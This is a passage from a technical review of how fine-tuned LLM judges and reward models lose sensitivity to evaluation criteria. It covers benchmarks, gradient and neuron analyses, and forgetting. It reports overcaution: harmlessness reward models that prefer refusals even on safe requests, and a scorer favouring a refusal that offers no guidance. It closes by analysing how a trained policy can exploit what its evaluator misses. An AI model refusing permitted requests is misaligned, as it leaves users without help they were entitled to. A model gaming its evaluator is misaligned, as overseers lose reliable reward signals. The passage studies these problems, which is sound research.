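The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier", meaning a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories using patterns from one data set. If every training prompt asks the same question in the same words, only the answers and verdicts vary, so a model can minimise its loss without using the question.

To support this, they trained three models on each judge's data. The first was a 7-billion-parameter language model that wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a simple classification layer. The third was DeBERTa, a text classifier about one-twentieth the size. On JudgeLM's test set they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. The three models' verdicts matched one another much more closely than they matched GPT-4's.

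This shows that a judge can do well on such a test set without following instructions, but not that the larger judges had lost the ability to follow them. The researchers found more direct evidence when they told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. Both kept to their old output format and gave no reasoning first.

Prometheus is also a problem for the explanation. Its training data contained thousands of different criteria, so training should have rewarded it for using them.

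The study's main weakness is that it compares the judges with GPT models rather than with the models they started from. Llama 2, the starting point for Auto-J and Prometheus, might have ignored the criterion too. Even recent general models sometimes ignore criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to check whether a programmer had combined similar tests. It saw some combined tests, overlooked the repetitive ones and passed the work. Another judge rewarded an answer for being in English because the user had written in English, although the rubric required something else. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels without changing their descriptions, and found that this affected every judge it tested to some degree.

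### Testing one criterion at a time

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. It evaluates judges that can read images as well as text, including both fine-tuned judges and their base models. It has 425 prompts with 1,425 human judgments, each about a single criterion. Of the prompts, 299 are open-ended, such as describing a photograph, and 126 are reasoning problems with a checkable answer.

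Nine doctoral students compared two responses to each prompt on criteria such as completeness, factuality and clarity, one criterion at a time. Three students labeled each comparison, and the researchers kept a label only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. For 315 prompts, one response was better on one criterion and the other was better on a different criterion. These conflicts show whether a judge changes its verdict when the criterion changes.

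For a prompt $x$, let $C_x$ be its set of criteria, $y_{x,c}$ the response that people preferred on criterion $c$, and $\hat{y}_{x,c}$ the judge's choice. *Pluralistic accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the judge gets every criterion right:

$$\text{PAcc} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mathbb{I}\left[\hat{y}_{x,c} = y_{x,c}\ \text{for every } c \in C_x\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

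The other two measures use only $X^*$, the prompts with a conflict. Let $P_x$ be the pairs of criteria on which people preferred different responses. *Trade-off sensitivity* is the share of these prompts on which the judge also gives different verdicts for at least one such pair, even if it gets them the wrong way round:

$$\text{TOS} = \frac{1}{|X^*|}\sum_{x \in X^*}\mathbb{I}\left[\hat{y}_{x,c} \neq \hat{y}_{x,d}\ \text{for some } (c,d) \in P_x\right]$$

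*Conflict matching rate* is the share of all conflicting pairs on which both of the judge's verdicts are right:

$$\text{CMR} = \frac{\sum_{x \in X^*}\sum_{(c,d) \in P_x}\mathbb{I}\left[\hat{y}_{x,c} = y_{x,c}\ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_{x,d} = y_{x,d}\right]}{\sum_{x \in X^*}|P_x|}$$

Suppose two responses to a prompt describe a street market. Response A covers the whole scene but mentions a dog that isn't there, while Response B leaves out some stalls but is accurate and easier to read. People prefer A for completeness and B for factuality and clarity. This gives two pairs of conflicting criteria, completeness with factuality and completeness with clarity.

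A judge chooses A for completeness, B for factuality and A for clarity. Its clarity verdict is wrong, so it gets 0 for pluralistic accuracy. It gave different verdicts on completeness and factuality, so it gets 1 for trade-off sensitivity. It matched one of the two conflicting pairs, so its conflict matching rate is 0.5. A judge that chose B every time would get 0 on all three measures, even though two of its three verdicts would be right.

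Trade-off sensitivity can also make a judge look better than it is. A judge that flipped a coin for each of the three criteria would give different verdicts on at least two of them 75% of the time. Its conflict matching rate would be only 25%, so the two measures need to be read together.

### Four judges and their base models

The table gives the results for open-ended prompts. The first three judges started from the same Qwen model, and the last from LLaVA-OneVision. The last column is the average accuracy on individual criteria.

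| Model | Pluralistic accuracy | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflict matching | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 9.41% | 36.14% | 17.28% | 54.39% |
| UnifiedReward | 18.06% | 16.50% | 8.38% | 55.17% |
| R1-Reward | 17.73% | 45.63% | 20.36% | 55.83% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 18.39% | 39.32% | 17.96% | 55.74% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (base) | 11.46% | 37.86% | 12.77% | 50.61% |
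| LLaVA-Critic | 11.70% | 43.20% | 14.17% | 45.69% |

UnifiedReward is the clearest case of a judge losing its ability to switch criteria. Its trade-off sensitivity and conflict matching rate both fell to less than half those of its base model. On reasoning problems, trade-off sensitivity fell even more, from 66.06% to 22.02%. On nearly four-fifths of the reasoning problems with a conflict, it failed to give different verdicts on different criteria where people did.

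A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this, because UnifiedReward's average accuracy rose slightly and its pluralistic accuracy almost doubled. That is possible because 93 of the 299 open-ended prompts contain no conflict, so a judge can get everything right on them by giving the same verdict each time.

R1-Reward started from the same base, but its trade-off sensitivity rose to 45.63%, which means it changed its verdict on about 20 more of the 206 open-ended prompts with a conflict. Its conflict matching rate rose by only 3 points, and both measures fell slightly on reasoning problems. The gain is small, but enough to show that training a judge doesn't always make it less responsive to the criterion.

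Both base models were already poor at this task. Every model in the table has a conflict matching rate below the 25% that coin flips would give, which suggests that each applied an overall preference to every criterion. Such a judge may still detect differences that its verdicts don't reflect. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied 21 judges and found that they often agreed about a response's qualities but weighted them differently.

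Xiong and colleagues blame the training data, which mostly recorded overall preferences and used few prompt formats. That explanation is plausible for UnifiedReward, but it doesn't account for why R1-Reward did better, so the training method or the particular data must also matter.

Accuracy on some individual criteria changed unexpectedly. All three Qwen-based judges got better at judging whether a response referred to what was actually in the image. But LLaVA-Critic's accuracy on factuality in open-ended responses fell from 43.10% to 29.82%, well below chance. A judge that favoured detailed responses could get the same result, because the benchmark favours pairs with conflicts and a longer, more detailed description has more chances to be wrong. LLaVA-Critic may therefore not have learned to prefer errors.

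The researchers found the same problem in three models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems, such as maths questions and charts, rather than to judge. All three started from the same Qwen model and were rewarded for correct answers. They became better at reasoning, but on the benchmark's reasoning problems they recognised fewer trade-offs and matched fewer conflicts than before. The paper shows the size of these losses only in a graph.

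### Specialised judges on custom criteria

A developer choosing a judge may care less about its base model than about whether a general model would judge better. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared five specialised models with Qwen2.5 7B, a general model about the same size as most of them. They used 534 examples from eight tasks, including detecting illegal advice, personal information and text that could harm a company's brand.

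All five specialised models did worse than the general model on average. Both sizes of ShieldGemma, a safety filter, performed about as well as random guessing. Granite 3 Guardian, another filter, beat the general model on four of the six tasks closest to its purpose, but it couldn't easily take on new tasks.

Four of the five were filters that weren't designed to follow custom criteria, so their failure is weak evidence about judges. The fifth, Prometheus 2, was designed to do this, but it beat the general model only on personal information. However, the test required a yes-or-no verdict, a format Prometheus 2 hadn't trained on, and provided no reference answers, which it normally relies on. It was also built on a Mistral model rather than Qwen. Biskupski and Kleber's results are therefore a good reason to test a specialised judge before using it on a new criterion, but they aren't evidence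 that judge training caused the weakness.

### Consistency is not sensitivity

There is also evidence that judge training helps. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test of whether a judge contradicts itself that needs no human labels. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares every pair among six answers, in both orders.

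Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ when it comes first, −1 if it prefers answer $j$, and 0 for a tie. Six answers make 15 pairs, and the inconsistency score for a question is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree:

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{I}\left[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\right]$$

A second measure counts how many verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict has to change.

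On the harder version of the test, where one model wrote all six answers, Qwen2.5-7B gave contradictory judgments on 81.5% of pairs. M-Prometheus-7B, a judge fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B, did so on 52.8%. Five of the six fine-tuned judges were more consistent than their base models. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, whose inconsistency rose from 68.7% to 75.7%.

Improvements this large matter because a judge whose verdict changes whenever the answers swap places can't apply any criterion reliably. If one of two answers is better, a judge that contradicts itself after the swap must be wrong in at least one order, so a judge's accuracy over both orders can't be higher than 1 − IPI/2. That limit is about 59% for the Qwen model and 74% for M-Prometheus-7B.

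But consistency makes higher accuracy possible without guaranteeing it. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself, as long as no two answers had the same length. It would score perfectly on both measures while ignoring accuracy, safety and everything else. SAGE also uses overall verdicts and doesn't change the criterion, so even a judge that tends to repeat itself, as UnifiedReward does, could do well on it.

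Feng and colleagues argue that consistency is nevertheless a good guide to accuracy. Across thirteen general models, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.80 with errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 with errors on RewardBench 2. But these models differ greatly in ability, and a stronger model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. So the correlation doesn't show that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate.

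JudgeLRM-7B is a counterexample. Judge training reduced its inconsistency in the SAGE tests to 64.3%, from 81.5% for its Qwen base. In *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), however, it was slightly less accurate than the same base on three of four benchmarks.

In SAGE, a judge's inconsistency also fell by 16.1% when it wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every comparison. Some of the contradictions therefore probably came from the judge changing its standards from one pair to the next.

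*Beyond Scores* (2026) offers a more direct sign that training can increase sensitivity. It examined Themis, a judge fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B to rate text. When the input was deliberately changed in eight kinds of ways, the base model changed its rating in about 39% of cases and Themis in many more. The added sensitivity is an improvement only where the change should affect the rating.

### A judge trained on discussions

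Qian and colleagues had several large models judge pairs of chatbot responses, discuss any disagreement and, if they still disagreed, pass the decision to a final model. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the same verdict as the human label, and used them to train a 14-billion-parameter judge to write out the whole discussion by itself.

They then used reinforcement learning with four separate rewards for reaching a correct verdict, producing a useful discussion, avoiding harmful or unnecessary discussion, and keeping to the required format. The method raises the weight of any reward below its target and lowers the weight of any above it, which prevents easy goals such as correct formatting from dominating training. All four rewards are for the judge's own work and are not criteria for judging the responses.

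The finished judge scored 91.3% on RewardBench, up from 86.2% for its Qwen3-14B base, and 87.5% on RM-Bench, up from 72.3%. RM-Bench includes pairs of a short, correct answer and a longer, better-formatted wrong one. Training therefore seems to have made the judge give more weight to accuracy, the opposite of what happened to LLaVA-Critic.

The effect on other criteria is less clear. *RLBFF* (2025) points out that RM-Bench and JudgeBench, another of the four benchmarks used for JudgePanel, mainly test correctness. A judge could improve on both and still give the same verdict when a prompt asks about clarity or repetition instead.

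### Does variety protect a judge?

If judges ignore the criterion because it never changes during training, varying it should help. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, tested this with 200 written principles, such as preferring clear language without jargon. They used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four strong language models ranked responses by how well they followed each principle, and the researchers used the rankings on which most of the models agreed. People also checked the test rankings.

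The judge was Qwen3-8B, trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning and then rank the responses. Most of the reward depended on how closely its scores and ranking matched the agreed ones. The table shows its accuracy on the 50 new principles, along with two variations.

| Judge | Accuracy on new principles |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with no judge training | 71.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with varied principles | 81.9% |
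| Supervised fine-tuning on the same data | 62.3% |
| Principles removed from training and testing | 67.4% |

With reinforcement learning, varied principles clearly helped, and the trained judge came close to GPT-4.1, which scored 82.5%. As the last row shows, the starting point is so high because a judge can rank many pairs correctly even without seeing the principle. This is probably because the response that follows the principle is often better in other ways too.

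More surprisingly, supervised fine-tuning on the same data (third row) left the judge 9 points worse than before training, so variety alone didn't protect it. Yu and colleagues suggest that supervised training led the judge to memorise examples instead of learning to apply principles. This fits *RL's Razor*, in which supervised training caused particularly severe forgetting. However, the training and test principles came from the same list, so it is unclear how well the judge trained with reinforcement learning would handle a very different kind of criterion.

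Supervised training can work better with more varied criteria. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) also started from Qwen3-8B, and trained a judge on 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria, with at most 25 examples per criterion from the public data sets. On new rubrics from the same sources, the judge chose the right level 75.4% of the time, against 49.8% for the base model.

They then tested both models on six benchmarks from other sources. The table shows how closely each model's ranking of responses matched the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

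| Benchmark | What people judged | RubriX | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.483 | 0.428 |
| QAGS | Factual support in summaries | 0.620 | 0.616 |
| ELLIPSE | Learners' essays | 0.515 | 0.485 |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | 0.320 | 0.273 |
| JudgmentBench | Legal answers | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| BiGGen | Responses with a separate rubric for each prompt | 0.434 | 0.527 |

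RubriX did at least slightly better than its base model on the first five benchmarks, although neither model was useful on legal answers. In BiGGen, each prompt has its own rubric, so a judge can't rely on a familiar criterion and most needs to read the one it is given. RubriX did worse than its base model in all nine BiGGen categories, with the largest drop in safety, from 0.545 to 0.362.

RubriX's design may cause some of this loss. It converts the response and each level of the rubric into separate lists of numbers, then chooses the level whose numbers are most similar to the response's. It never processes the response and the levels together, which makes it hard to check a specific fact that the rubric requires. Fine-tuning an ordinary judge on the same examples would show how much of the drop on BiGGen comes from the training itself.

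## Why does sensitivity to a criterion fade or reverse?

Two criteria may pull an evaluator's weights in opposite directions or compete for the same neurons. Sensitivity to an earlier criterion may also drift once training no longer includes that criterion. The evaluator may rely on an easier feature, such as refusal, that usually accompanies the correct label. Or it may still encode the information relevant to a criterion but stop using it in its score. Reliance on an easier feature best explains reversal, and drift fits the partial losses after later training, but none of the studies below tests all of these explanations on one evaluator.

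### Do the criteria pull in opposite directions?

Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If two criteria have opposite gradients, every step that improves one makes the other worse. Bhandari and colleagues checked for this during the second stage of their DPO runs. At intervals they took the gradient from the current training data and another from a fixed batch of pairs for the first criterion, and computed the cosine of the angle between them:

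$$\cos = \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{new}}\|\,\|g_{\text{old}}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, −1 means opposite directions and 0 means a right angle. Each of the eight runs had an average cosine between −0.007 and +0.028. The researchers conclude that direct opposition was probably not the main cause of forgetting, and suggest drift or a difference in the two signals' strength instead.

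These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a gradient from a small batch can be mostly noise. Suppose the consistent parts of the two gradients are exactly opposite and have a length of 1, and each batch adds a random part with a length of 10. With millions of weights, the random parts are nearly at right angles to each other and to the consistent parts, so the cosine is about −1/101, or −0.01. Over hundreds of steps, the random parts largely cancel, while the consistent parts add up. The cosine between two batches for the *same* criterion would show how small the value is even when the consistent parts fully agree, but Bhandari and colleagues do not report it.

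They also found that the second stage's overall change was again at right angles to the LoRA weights after stage one. But LoRA starts with random numbers in one of its two matrices. With the usual starting values, those numbers alone would give the weights a length of about 48.9, and the measured lengths after stage one were 48.8 to 49.4. The comparison was therefore mostly with the random starting values, and almost any update would be at right angles to those.

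Forgetting did not depend simply on how far the weights moved. They moved about 16% of that length on UltraFeedback, where the model forgot neither criterion, and about 5% on HelpSteer2, where accuracy on the first criterion fell by 6 to 9 points.

A cosine for the whole model can also hide conflict in some of its parts. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored each attention head, a component that selects which earlier words to draw on. A head scored high if its gradients for safety and general ability conflicted and general ability depended on it more than safety did. They then trained three chat models for safety, changing only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring quarter of heads.

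Training the high-scoring heads cut the Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 91.0% to 36.2%, while training the low-scoring heads cut it only to 83.8%. Average safety rose from 57% to 77% with the high-scoring heads and to 82% with the low-scoring ones. The choice of heads clearly mattered. However, the score combines a head's importance with how much its gradients conflict, so some of the damage may have come from changing important heads, whether or not their gradients conflicted.

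### Do the criteria compete for the same neurons?

Tanwar and Atanasova studied the neurons inside their small reward models rather than the training steps. A neuron is a unit in the network whose output, called its activation, feeds into later layers. For each single-criterion model, they averaged every neuron's activation over data for that criterion and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest averages.

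The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. The paper defines overlap as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one of the sets, so 50% overlap would mean that two-thirds of each set was shared. But according to the paper, shared neurons make up under 5% of the network, which suggests that about half of each set was shared.

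Random neurons are a weak baseline for the overlap between the two sets. Both reward models started from the same language model, so a neuron that was highly active on almost any text would probably end up in both sets. Comparing the sets with the neurons most active on unrelated text would show how much of the overlap is related to the two criteria.

Tanwar and Atanasova then set the selected activations to zero. The harmlessness-only models scored about 12 points lower on harmlessness tests and slightly higher on helpfulness tests. The helpfulness-only models scored 7 points lower on helpfulness tests and about 5 points higher on harmlessness tests. The researchers conclude that the neurons for one criterion suppress the other.

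A simpler explanation is that the damage just made the verdicts less decisive. An evaluator that is almost always wrong will improve when its preference weakens, even if no better preference replaces it. The harmlessness-only models rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on safe requests that sound unsafe and fell from 95.8% to 71.9% on dangerous requests. The helpfulness-only models rose from 0.2% to 14.1% on dangerous requests. All three results moved toward 50%, and the scores bunched more closely around zero, as they would if the verdicts had become less decisive.

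Removing neurons from the jointly trained models provided some evidence of competition. Removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while removing the neurons specific to either criterion lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The groups of neurons may have differed in size and activity, though, so this doesn't prove that sharing made the neurons important.

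The last experiment was a patching test, which copies activations from one model into another. Tanwar and Atanasova replaced the shared neurons' activations in the joint model with those from the helpfulness-only model, and separately with those from the harmlessness-only model. They scored a test +1 if both replacements moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

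On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for random ones. The shared neurons could therefore push the joint model in either direction, depending on which source model supplied their activations. On helpfulness tests, the average was −0.039, too close to zero to show a conflict. But the two source models give opposite verdicts on most refusals, so activations from any neurons that carry those verdicts should push in opposite directions. The test shows that the shared neurons carry the disagreement, but it doesn't show that sharing them caused it.

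### How both results can hold

Two updates can be at right angles and still change the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is $u_1x_1 + u_2x_2$. If helpfulness training changes only $u_1$ and harmlessness training changes only $u_2$, the cosine between the two updates is 0, but both alter the neuron's activation.

A change at right angles to the old weights can even reverse a verdict. Suppose the earlier two-weight scorer has a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness. A response that is one unit more helpful than its rival but 1.2 units less harmless then wins by a margin of 1. Raising only the harmlessness weight to 1 changes that margin to −0.2, so the rival wins.

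*OrthAlign* (2025) divides the directions in which a model's weights can change, so that later training stages interfere less with earlier ones. This is a stricter separation than a cosine near 0 between two long lists of weights. When it trained models on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn, it beat the strongest alternatives by an average of 3% to 5% on each.

The gradients that Bhandari and colleagues measured can't show what any neuron does. Tanwar and Atanasova recorded activations only after training, so their recordings can't show which training steps produced the conflict.

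### Does forgetting follow the size of the shift?

An evaluator's sensitivity to an old criterion can drift when training no longer includes pairs for it, even if the new criterion doesn't conflict with the old one. *RL's Razor* links forgetting to the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts. This offers a way to predict the damage without any old data.

The clearest test used a small network trained first on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then only on telling even digits from odd ones. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change and 52% to 55% for measures of activation change. In language models with 3 billion parameters,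 KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

In the same study, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the starting network's own predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that the size of the shift from those predictions matters, not just the training method.

Later results are more mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in lost performance. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images and text on five kinds of problem in turn, including navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning still caused substantial forgetting, and a KL penalty on the new task's data didn't prevent it.

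Luo and colleagues argue that the shift has to be measured on the old task, and prove a limit on the loss in average reward:

$$|\eta_{\text{old}} - \eta_{\text{new}}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D}$$

Here $\eta_{\text{old}}$ and $\eta_{\text{new}}$ are the average rewards on the old task before and after the new training, $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $D$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1, responses of at most 100 tokens and $D = 0.0002$, the average reward on the old task can change by at most 0.1. KL divergence measured on the new task doesn't limit this change unless the two tasks are similar.

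It is not obvious that this applies to evaluators, because a reward model produces a score, not a distribution over text. A developer could still measure a similar shift by using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert score margins into probabilities. For example, if the margin between two responses falls from 1.5 to 0.3, the probability that the better one wins falls from 82% to 57%.

As a rough check, the table uses the runs by Bhandari and colleagues to compare the average margin gained on the second criterion during stage two with the change in accuracy on the first criterion.

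| Data set | First criterion | Second criterion | Margin gained on second | Accuracy change on first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.79 | −5.6 points |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.97 | −10.7 points |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 1.03 | −6.0 points |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 4.14 | −9.0 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0.81 | +0.3 points |
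| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 11.87 | −9.9 points |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 6.10 | +2.7 points |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 9.59 | +1.7 points |

Within each data set, performance on the first criterion was worse in the training order with the larger shift. The pattern does not hold across data sets, because UltraFeedback had large shifts and no forgetting. That fits the argument that forgetting depends on the relationship between the old and new data as well as the size of the shift. The check is crude, because a margin is not a KL divergence and reversing the order also changes which criterion could be forgotten.

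*RL's Razor* also gives a reason to doubt that reward models are as protected from forgetting as models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from their own responses. SimPO, which like most reward models learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses, caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. A judge trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning does learn from its own responses, so it is more likely to have this protection.

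### Learning the easier feature

An evaluator may never learn a criterion properly if something easier predicts the labels. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. In one experiment, the researchers brightened every picture of a dog and darkened every picture of a cat. The network learned to classify the pictures by brightness alone.

The Bradley-Terry loss can produce the same effect, because a pair's influence on training is proportional to $1 - \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is its margin. At a margin of 0, this factor is 0.5. If a preference for refusals raises the margin to 4, the factor drops to 0.018, about 28 times smaller. Training on the pair then does almost nothing to teach the evaluator to recognise harm itself.

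*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for a logistic loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. When two features are linked in the training data, strengthening the dominant one reduces the trained network's response to the other. The proof covers two features in a simplified, very wide network. In experiments on a small network, longer training and several standard remedies didn't help.

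The harmlessness-only reward models fit this account well, since they preferred refusals almost as often on safe requests as on unsafe ones. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives an example from a different reward model. A user asked for help with a phishing website, and both responses refused. One offered lawful guidance and scored 12.31 for harmlessness and 11.81 for helpfulness. The other just called phishing a serious crime and scored 18.50 for harmlessness and −5.06 for helpfulness. The harmlessness scorer apparently preferred the refusal that offered no guidance.

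Gradient starvation can explain why an evaluator is insensitive to a criterion, but inversion also requires the criterion to be negatively correlated with the labels. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that helpfulness and harmlessness reward models ranked pairs of responses to HH-RLHF prompts the same way only 26% of the time. Their scores had a rank correlation of −0.65, close to the −0.6 that produced inversion in the two-weight scorer. This evidence is partly circular, because if each reward model already penalises the other criterion, their scores will be more negatively correlated than the criteria are. People's ratings of the same responses on both criteria would be a better test.

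The 2020 paper's remedy is to penalise large outputs, which for a reward model would mean penalising large margins. Easy pairs would then keep some influence on training, and the model would have more chance to learn weaker features. But if the more helpful answer in a pair is nearly always the more harmful one, a penalty on margins can't remove that correlation from the data.

### Information that the score leaves out

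A judge's internal activations can contain information about a criterion that the judge's score doesn't reflect. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two general 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The models rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and experts had rated the same summaries on those criteria.

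The researchers recorded each judge's activations just before it gave a rating. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and kept the features linked to high or low expert ratings. They then trained a *probe*, a simple model that predicts the expert rating from these features, on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320.

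The table shows agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative number means systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, own score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, own score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
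| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, although the differences for relevance were small enough to be noise. For fluency, the judge seems to have contained the right information but produced scores that inverted the criterion. The prompt may have contributed to the inversion, because it asked for text without formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

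The probes also had the advantage of being trained on expert ratings, which the judges were not. To control for this, Haldar and colleagues trained another simple model on the same ratings, using only the probabilities the judge assigned to the five possible scores. Agreement on fluency rose to 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen. Most of the gap therefore came from how the judge turned its output into a rating, but the activations still contained some additional information.

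This doesn't show that specialised training causes such a gap, because neither judge had been fine-tuned for this task. The evidence is also correlational, so a judge may never use the features the probe detects. A developer could test for the gap by training probes for accuracy before and after harmlessness training. If the probe still detects accuracy afterwards but the score no longer tracks it, the evaluator has kept information about accuracy that it doesn't use in scoring.

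### Hidden or erased?

A lost criterion takes less training to recover if earlier training only hid it than if it erased it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model on ten examples designed to make it obey every request. Its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%. Training the model on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%.

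That recovery doesn't prove that the old safety training had survived, because refusing is easy to learn. Giving the same ten refusals to a model with no safety training would help show whether they are enough to teach refusal on their own.

In a more convincing experiment, they taught a model facts about invented people and trained it to answer questions about them, then trained it on new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Retraining on half of the old questions restored accuracy on the *other* half to about 96%, even when the retraining was done at the end of the new training. The model could not have learned those answers from the retraining data.

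The gradients of the old and new tasks opposed each other during the first 150 steps. Bhandari and colleagues typically measured their gradients every 100 steps, so they could have missed a brief conflict at the start of stage two.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how this kind of loss can happen. If the new answers have something in common, training first pushes all the model's internal representations in the same direction. The old facts remain distinct from one another, but the model now favours the new kind of answer. A slower process then changes individual facts and does lasting damage.

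The experiment used a language model with 1 billion parameters. When the new facts were arbitrary, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered as training continued on new facts alone. When the new facts had a useful pattern, such as car models that hint at a carmaker, recall didn't recover, because the shared shift kept helping with the new task. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases.

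A shift common to both responses should do less harm in a reward model, because it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the margin. But most language models also rescale their representations to a fixed length, so a common shift can still shrink the margin. For example, if the part that distinguishes two responses has length 1 and the shift has length 3 at right angles to it, the total length is √10, and rescaling shrinks the margin to about 32% of its former size. The better response still scores higher, and reversing the order requires a shift that affects refusals and answers differently.

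A preference for refusals keeps lowering the loss on harmlessness pairs, so more harmlessness training probably won't undo it. A developer could instead try removing the strongest direction from the update, then retest helpfulness and harmlessness. Palit and colleagues found that this edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it might weaken harmlessness too.

Replaying old data during training may preserve a reward model's information about earlier criteria better than it preserves the use of that information in the score. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found that classification networks kept useful features with only a small amount of replay, but the final layer needed far more to keep using them well. If reward models behave the same way, a developer could replay a little old data during training and then refit only the scoring layer. The refit would still need labels for every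 criterion the developer wants to recover, and if the refusal was the preferred response in nearly all the harmlessness pairs, refitting could bring back the preference for refusing.

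## Does the trained model exploit what its evaluator misses?

Whether a policy becomes less accurate when its evaluator ignores accuracy depends on what else changes in the responses as the score rises.

The formula behind DPO makes this precise. The best policy for the standard training objective, $\pi^*$, is the reference policy with each response's probability reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score. For any quality $b$ of a response, such as its helpfulness, the average then changes by

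$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[b] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(b,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

A quality with no weight in the score therefore changes only if it correlates with the rewarded qualities across the reference policy's responses.

Suppose harmlessness and helpfulness both follow a normal distribution among those responses, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. If the score gives them weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, their averages change by

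$$\Delta_A = \frac{w_A + \rho\, w_B}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_B = \frac{\rho\, w_A + w_B}{\beta}$$

The table uses $\rho = -0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The last row is the earlier two-weight scorer that learned to penalise helpfulness.

| Weight on harmlessness | Weight on helpfulness | Change in harmlessness | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +1.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | +2.0 | −1.2 |
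| 0.39 | −0.37 | +1.2 | −1.2 |

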